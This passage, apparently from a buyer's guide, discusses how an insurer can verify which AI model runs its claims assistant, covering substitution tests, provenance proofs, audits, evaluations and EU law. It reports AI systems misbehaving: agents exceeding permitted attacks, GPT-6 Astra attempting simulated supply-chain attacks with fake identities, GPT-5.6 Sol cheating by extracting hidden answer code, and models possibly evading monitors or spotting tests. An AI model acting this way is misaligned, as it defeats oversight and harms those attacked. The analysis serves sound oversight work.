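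Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of several models and found that CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. This is a reason to use such tests with more care. Nikolić and colleagues measure similarity differently, but heavy further training could cause errors in their test too. They also assume that the supplier is not trying to avoid detection.

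*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test for cases where the tester has full access to the possible parent but can only read text from the suspect. The tester builds prompts from the parent's logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. This would suit a case like Composer 2, because Kimi's weights are public and anyone with enough hardware could compute its logits. *Stemma* assumes that the suspect's provider may know how the test works but has not seen the particular prompts.

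Testing a finished product is harder. The claims assistant has standing instructions and filters, so it may reply to a random fragment of text by asking for a claim number. The insurer would probably need the supplier to let it query the model directly, and a supplier with something to hide might refuse.

### When an API model changes unseen

An insurer that buys a product built on a well-known API model knows which model it is paying for. It usually worries instead about whether that model is producing the answers, which it cannot see. The provider could replace the model without changing the name, the price or the web page.

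A difference in the answers could have several causes, and only some of them involve dishonesty:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | The provider moves customers to a new version | The provider's notices and their dates |
| Compression | The host stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory | The answers match those of a compressed copy of the same model |
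| Fault | An engineer installs the wrong chat template | The answers return to normal after a repair, or only one host has the problem |
| Deliberate substitution | A cheaper model answers under the expensive model's name | The answers match the cheaper model better than the named one |

Undisclosed compression is the least clear case. A host may honestly regard the compressed model as the same product, even though compression can change which requests it refuses.

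A tester has to compare many answers from each source because individual answers vary. Most products choose words partly at random, and differences between GPUs add to the variation.

An early method of this kind came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They treated the question as a two-sample test. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the API, and measures how similar answers are within each set and between the two. If *k* measures the similarity of two answers, *x* and *x*′ come from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ come from the API, the gap between the sets is

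average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The gap between the two sets of answers is close to zero when both come from the same model. To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester can repeatedly pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the gap.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied their test to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test detects a difference but not its cause, so these results do not show how many services committed fraud. The results are also over two years old, and hosts change their software often.

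*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that substitute models and try to avoid being caught. It finds that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle changes to the model, or substitution in only some requests. Tests that use the probabilities a model gives to its tokens are stronger, but many APIs do not reveal those probabilities.

Partial substitution is hard to detect because it dilutes the difference between the models. Suppose the genuine model mentions the policy number in 50 per cent of its summaries and a cheaper one in 30 per cent. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, a tester needs about 90 answers from each source for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the provider uses it for one request in ten, the rate falls only from 50 to 48 per cent, and the tester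 needs nearly 10,000 answers from each source for the same chance. A real test would combine many such differences, but all of them would be diluted in the same way.

The provider might also recognise the tests. If test prompts look nothing like insurance claims, the provider can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. The insurer should therefore make its test prompts look like ordinary claims and mix them in with its real work.

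These methods need a trusted copy for comparison, which exists for an open-weight model such as Llama but not for GPT-6 Astra. An insurer using Astra can only save a large set of answers when it first approves the product, then repeat the prompts later and compare the results. This would reveal many changes, but not a substitution made before approval, because the saved answers would come from the substitute.

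### Proving which model ran

Statistical tests could become unnecessary if the provider could prove which weights produced an answer. The two main ways to do this both need the provider's cooperation.

The first uses a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. Some recent GPUs have one. When the host loads a model, the processor can compute a hash of the software and the weights and sign it with a key that the chip maker built in. The insurer would check that the signed hash matches hash C, which its supplier recorded for the claims assistant, and then send its requests over a connection that ends inside the secure area.

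This also works for an API model, because a provider can publish a hash without publishing the weights. The slowdown is usually modest, so most of the cost is in suitable hardware and engineering. The insurer still has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken secure areas before. The insurer also needs to know that the software inside uses the measured weights and doesn't forward the requests it receives to another machine.

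The second way uses cryptographic proofs, so the customer does not have to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of its weights that does not reveal them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. The customer can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

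Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. The zkLLM system (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model makes one pass for each token it generates. Later systems may be faster, but proving every answer from a large commercial model would still take a great deal of computing.

Spot checks could cost far less than proving every answer. The provider would commit to a record of every answer, and the insurer would later pick 50 at random and ask for proofs. If a tenth of the answers had come from another model, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This would catch a provider that regularly substitutes models, but could easily miss one that did so for a single afternoon.

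## What independent auditors can establish

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model handles insurance claims properly. An insurer with no machine-learning staff might prefer to rely on someone who has examined the model and gains nothing from its sale. But the insurer would learn little from the phrase "independently audited", because a supplier could use it after an evaluator spent ten days sending prompts to the model, or after a certifier inspected the supplier's procedures without sending any.

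### Tests, audits and certificates

A test measures how one version of a model performs on a set of tasks. If an outside laboratory finds that Astra resists most hidden instructions, that result applies to the version tested, under the laboratory's conditions. The insurer can conclude much less from it about the next version, or about a product that connects the model to company records.

Besides testing the model, an audit of a company's safety practices covers matters that prompting cannot reveal, such as who decides that a model is ready for release and what happens after an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, using non-public information. A favourable audit would also give the insurer some reason to trust the developer's next model, because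 much the same people and procedures will produce it.

Certification usually means ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and keep improving its arrangements. A certification body checks that the arrangements exist and that staff follow them, and normally returns every year. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for the model.

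A supplier with a valid certificate could therefore sell an assistant that misreads flood exclusions. The certificate would still suggest that someone at the supplier is responsible for handling such errors. The insurer should also read the scope stated on the certificate, because the certificate may cover a different product or office.

### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can establish depends mainly on what the company lets them see.

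| Access | Identity | Integrity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Statistical evidence only | Can reveal some changes, but can't confirm an exact file | How the product answers the prompts tried |
| Queries with safeguards off | Statistical evidence only | Can reveal some changes, but can't confirm an exact file | What the model would do if its filters failed |
| Weights | Strong evidence of a shared ancestor | Exact check, given the publisher's hash | Stronger attacks, backdoor scans and trial fine-tuning |
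| Training records | What the developer recorded as going into the model | Can link a hash to a training run | Possible causes of bad behaviour, such as poisoned data |
| Staff | Explanations for gaps in the records | Who is able to replace the model | Incidents and doubts that nobody wrote down |

An auditor who has a model's weights still needs evidence that customers get the same weights. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety tests proof against deception. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A developer could similarly show auditors a better-behaved model than the one it sells. A signed hash of the tested model would make this harder.

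*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Query access gives concrete evidence about the system, whatever the model's internal design, and is less risky for the developer than stronger access. The paper also says that answers in an audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is harder to accept now that some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested.

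Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send prompts, which finds failures largely by trial and error. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer most likely, and so find failures that nobody would have guessed. They can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether this brings out an ability it seemed to lack, which would show that safety training had only hidden the ability.

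Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, the code and the developer's internal test results, because it helps auditors decide what to test. For example, an auditor who searched the training files for odd text that appears only on approved invoices might find the dishonest garage's phrase in an afternoon.

Casper and colleagues make a convincing case that auditors should have access to a model's weights when looking for hidden or deliberate faults. The case is weaker for the insurer's main worry, errors on flood claims, because auditors can measure those with query access and many past claims, and the weights would add little. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had, which would help readers of any audit.

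Developers limit access partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have a developer's employees watch evaluators work and to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

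Tests with the safeguards off can also go wrong. OpenAI describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disabled a model's filters and gave AI agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. Investigators identified 19 events in which agents apparently exceeded that permission, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on how it had tightened the security of its tests and what work remained.

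Casper and colleagues think that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce such risks. Auditors could work in a secure room, for example, or run calculations on the weights without being able to copy them. These measures would protect the weights better than trade secrets, because auditors would still remember what they had read about how a company trains its models. Another difficulty, according to one of Reuters' sources, is that the information a developer most wants to protect may be what an auditor needs to judge the risk.

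### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summarised its purpose as stopping AI companies from evaluating their own work. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors at dozens of organisations. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at the higher levels.

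An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit of one system typically takes a few weeks. The auditors query several versions of the model under different settings and receive limited non-public information about the system and the decisions behind it.

At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the work takes at least several months and also covers the company's practices. The auditors get a partial view inside the main systems and can remove each safeguard to see what it contributes. They interview staff and see samples of the training logs, some of the training data and information about past incidents. They also see how the company allocated its computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

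The other two levels go further. A summary of the interview with Brundage describes the highest as "treaty-grade", which presumably means good enough for governments that don't trust each other.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The argument by Casper and colleagues counts against stopping there, because an AAL-1 audit still depends mostly on queries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, for instance. (Apollo, which tests models for deception, was preparing to offer embedded evaluation itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.)

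A more practical objection is that developers can refuse to be audited. The Decoder reports that, without a legal requirement, AVERI's supporters look to business customers and insurers to demand audits. One insurer buying a claims assistant could not make OpenAI admit auditors, but many large customers together might. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, the industry it wants audited. Brundage takes their support as a sign that people who know the companies from inside want more accountability.

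The levels also apply only to developers. An AAL-4 audit of the base model's developer would not cover the supplier's fine-tuning or anything the host did to the file.

### Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests prominent Chinese models soon after their release. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

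ExploitBench, a public benchmark, contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks the month before. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code. The best models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

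The second test simulates a company network with about 20 machines, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into it completely. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is wide, running from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

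The evaluators ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They first published their results on 23 July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They tested the American models with safeguards disabled, so the comparison is of raw capability. The most useful finding for a company considering Kimi K3 may be that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The assessment does not cover backdoors, the training data or accuracy at office work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a longer report from earlier in July, did rate that model's safeguards and security, and found them mixed.

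In its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, UK AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that others rely on.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave the opposite impression. It reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket notes that the announcement omitted independent findings, which OpenAI included in the system card, that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Both accounts may be accurate, since the tests differed, but someone who read only the announcement would have concluded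 that overstepping was no longer a problem.

UK AISI's finding does not show how often Astra would do this for a customer, because the attacks took place in simulations. A test of a pre-release version also does not show whether OpenAI changed the model before selling it. For the insurer, the result is mainly another reason to limit what the assistant can access.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows a test failing to produce a usable number. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. In simplified form, it fits a curve to the results:

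*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* increases. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. The estimate for a strong model therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks.

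Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
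| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) considers none of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual restrictions, its full written reasoning, and reports of internal incidents, some of which involved deception. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this misbehaviour, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. This seems right for clumsy misbehaviour, but a model that hid its intentions well would leave no incidents to report. METR acknowledged this and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors.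 METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to rule this out. On this reasoning, the fall in serious flags from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's own tests could mean that Astra behaves better or that it evades detection better.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

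### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, so they do not depend on developers' fees, but governments have their own interests. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, a NIST announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His remarks are a reason to read CAISI's numbers more closely than the political statements about them. The remarks do not make the measurements wrong, and anyone can repeat a public benchmark such as ExploitBench.

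Non-profit evaluators often work for developers without payment. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and had ten business days of API access. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). The evaluation examined whether the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. A supplier could truthfully tell the insurer that "METR evaluated this model", but that would not mean METR had found the model safe.

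METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Evaluators need another source of funding if developers do not pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group,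 and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

How an evaluator is chosen may matter more than whether it is paid. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to be tactful even if it works for free. Publishing the terms of access, as METR does, at least lets readers judge how much freedom the evaluator had.

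Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Sol. UK AISI's result for Astra was current for no longer than that, because OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer might replace the model before the auditors finish. Findings about how a company monitors its models should stay valid longer than test scores, which may be the best argument for auditing companies as well as models.

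### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the developer to fix problems before publication.

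Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval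 to publish.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator without access to internal data could hardly have challenged Anthropic about the threshold.

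The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for how it supports the conclusions.

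Small teams also limit what auditors can establish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his point. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

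OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
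| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, with OpenAI approving the staff |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations | Faults that develop during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

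Access to staff is the most disputed part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

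Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, an interview is less useful to an auditor if the employee fears losing their job over it.

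Transluce's six weeks start in early December and Apollo's project lasts four months, so most of the findings will not appear before 2027. They will concern OpenAI, and none of these programmes covers the companies that fine-tune and host other developers' models. If the insurer wants an independent assessment of its claims assistant, it will probably have to commission one, and its contract will have to require the supplier and the host to give the auditor access.

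## Who is responsible under law and contract

The insurer has a contract with its supplier but probably none with the host or the developer of the base model, so its auditor can examine those companies only under commitments the supplier has obtained from them. If a policy covers a flood, the insurer owes the customer the money regardless of what the claims assistant recommended. The EU's Solvency II rules also keep an insurer fully responsible for work it outsources. The insurer therefore bears the loss first and must then try to recover it from someone else.

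### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers

The second supplier, whose assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra, buys access from OpenAI. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplied them "as is". It did not guarantee that outputs would be accurate or that it would correct defects, and it made the customer solely responsible for judging whether an output was accurate and suited the customer's purpose. OpenAI has since replaced this agreement, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same disclaimer in OpenAI's terms in July 2026.

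Under the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* online in November 2026, Anthropic does not warrant that its services match their documentation. The customer must decide whether outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them. It must also warn its own users to check factual statements in the outputs before relying on them. A supplier that built a product on Claude for an insurer, for example, would have to give the insurer's claims handlers that warning.

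Both companies will indemnify customers against some intellectual property claims, which means paying the customer's damages if, for example, somebody claims the model copied their work. Neither indemnifies customers against wrong answers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the indemnity for outputs lapses if the customer disabled safety features, modified the output, or combined it with products that OpenAI did not provide. The assistant combines Astra with the supplier's software and the insurer's documents, so OpenAI could argue that the indemnity covers very little of what the assistant writes.

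Customers also give indemnities. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required them to cover it against third-party claims related to the applications they built. If a policyholder sued OpenAI over the claims assistant, the supplier, as OpenAI's customer, would have to pay, with no upper limit. OpenAI capped most of its own liability at what the customer had paid it in the previous 12 months. Anthropic has a similar cap but asks for a narrower indemnity, covering the data that customers supply and any use that breaks its rules.

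Suppose the supplier pays OpenAI £40,000 a year, and a fault in Astra costs the insurer £500,000. If the insurer recovers the full amount from the supplier, the supplier can normally recover at most £40,000 from OpenAI, and only by showing that OpenAI broke the agreement. Misreading a flood exclusion probably wouldn't be a breach, because OpenAI never promised accurate outputs.

These terms may also make testing harder. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from reverse engineering the services or bypassing their safety measures, and Anthropic also forbids reverse engineering. Testing the assistant on old claims should be allowed. A determined attempt to jailbreak the model, or to work out its ancestry from its answers, might break the terms, so the supplier should get written permission before trying either.

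### What comes with a free download

The insurer's original supplier accepted a licence when it downloaded its base model. Licences vary, but OpenAI's gpt-oss and many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache License 2.0, a 2004 licence written for ordinary software. Under its terms, the publisher gives no warranty and accepts almost no liability, and users alone are responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose.

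The Apache licence requires a basic record of origin. Anyone who distributes a modified version must mark the files they changed with a notice. However, the supplier gives the insurer only a web page, and the modified files go only to the host, so the insurer would never see the notices.

Some developers ask for more, including Moonshot. Its licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model behind Composer 2, requires commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently. This rule protects Moonshot's reputation more than safety, but it would also tell customers which model they were using. Most suppliers of insurance software are far too small for it to apply.

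The Apache licence also lets a supplier offer its own warranty, at its own risk, and charge for it. An insurer that wants a warranty on an open-weight model can therefore pay its supplier to provide one.

### What a buyer can negotiate

Standard terms leave most of the insurer's concerns to its contract with the supplier.

| Subject | OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Anthropic's main terms | What the insurer could ask of its supplier |
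|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Service matches its documentation | No warranty | A maximum error rate on an agreed set of old claims |
| Changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No promise of notice | Notice before any change to the weights, compression, instructions or host |
| Audit | A copy of security audit reports, once a year | No right to audit | Access for an auditor whom the insurer chooses, at the host as well |
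| Origin | No record promised | No record promised | The base model's name and hash, and a list of later changes |

OpenAI's promise about changes may not cover an update that made the model refuse fewer harmful requests or read exclusions differently, because such an update might not reduce the model's functionality. When OpenAI sends a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is barely long enough to run a test on old claims. The audit reports cover OpenAI's security controls, so they wouldn't help the customer assess the model's behaviour.

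A large buyer can sometimes get better terms. In a version of its terms for US government customers, distributed by the reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI makes a small concession by promising a partial refund if it discontinues a service they have paid for.

An EU insurer has more bargaining power over audits than most customers. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies to include certain terms in their contracts with technology providers. If the service supports a critical or important function, which probably includes claims handling, the contract must give the insurer and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. A supplier that refuses these terms is asking the insurer to break the law, so its refusal is much harder to defend than if the audit rights were optional.

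An audit right doesn't oblige the supplier to keep useful records, however. If the supplier never recorded which version of the base model it downloaded, an auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to find out. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep such records from the first day.

### The EU AI Act by role

The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that have no contract with the insurer. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. In the insurer's chain, the developer is the provider of a model, the supplier is the provider of a system built on that model, and the insurer is a deployer.

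The EU changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026.

| Who has the duty | Main duties | Start |
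|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market then |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Test the model, including by attacking it; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | As for Article 53 |
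| Provider of a high-risk system (Chapter III) | Manage risks, document and test the system, make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

Article 53 is the most useful part of the Act for tracing a model. It requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, how it is designed, which licence applies, what type of data went into it and where that data came from. The supplier receives this information, but the Act doesn't entitle the insurer to a copy, so the insurer would have to ask for one in its contract.

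A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, is exempt from preparing this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The supplier that downloaded its base model may therefore have a weaker legal claim to information than the one that rents Astra. It has the weights, and the developer must still publish a summary of the training content, but neither would show how the developer tested the model.

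The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which Astra's almost certainly did. Article 55 is aimed at dangers that could spread across the EU, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so a developer could comply fully without testing the model on insurance claims.

### Whether the claims assistant counts as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that handles flood claims. The supplier therefore wouldn't need to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or risk management, even after December 2027, and Article 26 wouldn't apply to the insurer. A few general duties would remain, such as supporting staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendments softened that duty, companies had to ensure that staff understood AI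 well enough.

The position changes if somebody uses the same assistant to price health insurance. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

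If the insurer's actuaries started using the claims assistant to set health premiums, the insurer could become the provider even if it didn't change the model's weights. It would then have to document and test the system. The original supplier would normally have to co-operate and give it technical information, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An insurer should check its supplier's terms for this exclusion before using the product for a new purpose.

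Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and tell the provider and the authorities if they find a serious problem. Even for these systems, it doesn't require deployers to verify a model's origin or test it before use. This is reasonable if the provider has done its work properly, but it leaves the insurer relying on the supplier much as before.

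There has been very little enforcement so far, because the high-risk duties have not started and the Commission has only been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. White & Case notes that the amendments extended supervision by the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, to some systems made by the same company as the underlying model. The AI Office might supervise a claims assistant sold by OpenAI itself, while national authorities would normally supervise one from an independent supplier.

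### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A supplier that changes a general-purpose model could also become the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The supplier's duties then cover only its changes.

A common estimate of the computing used in training is

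calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights doesn't change how many there are, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, and the supplier fine-tunes it on 40,000 past claims of 2,000 tokens each. Three passes through the claims make 240 million tokens. The supplier would need more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold, about 20,000 times as many.

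Cursor, by contrast, would probably count as a provider of Composer 2 when selling it in the EU, and so would have to document what it changed. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's training did, which is nine times the threshold.

The computing threshold is a sensible way to decide who has in effect built a new model, but a poor guide to safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a criterion for regulating companies that modify models should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure and hard to game. Computing is fairly easy to measure. But training a model on a few thousand harmless examples can weaken its refusals, so a supplier could do serious damage with thousands of times less computing than the threshold.

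### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

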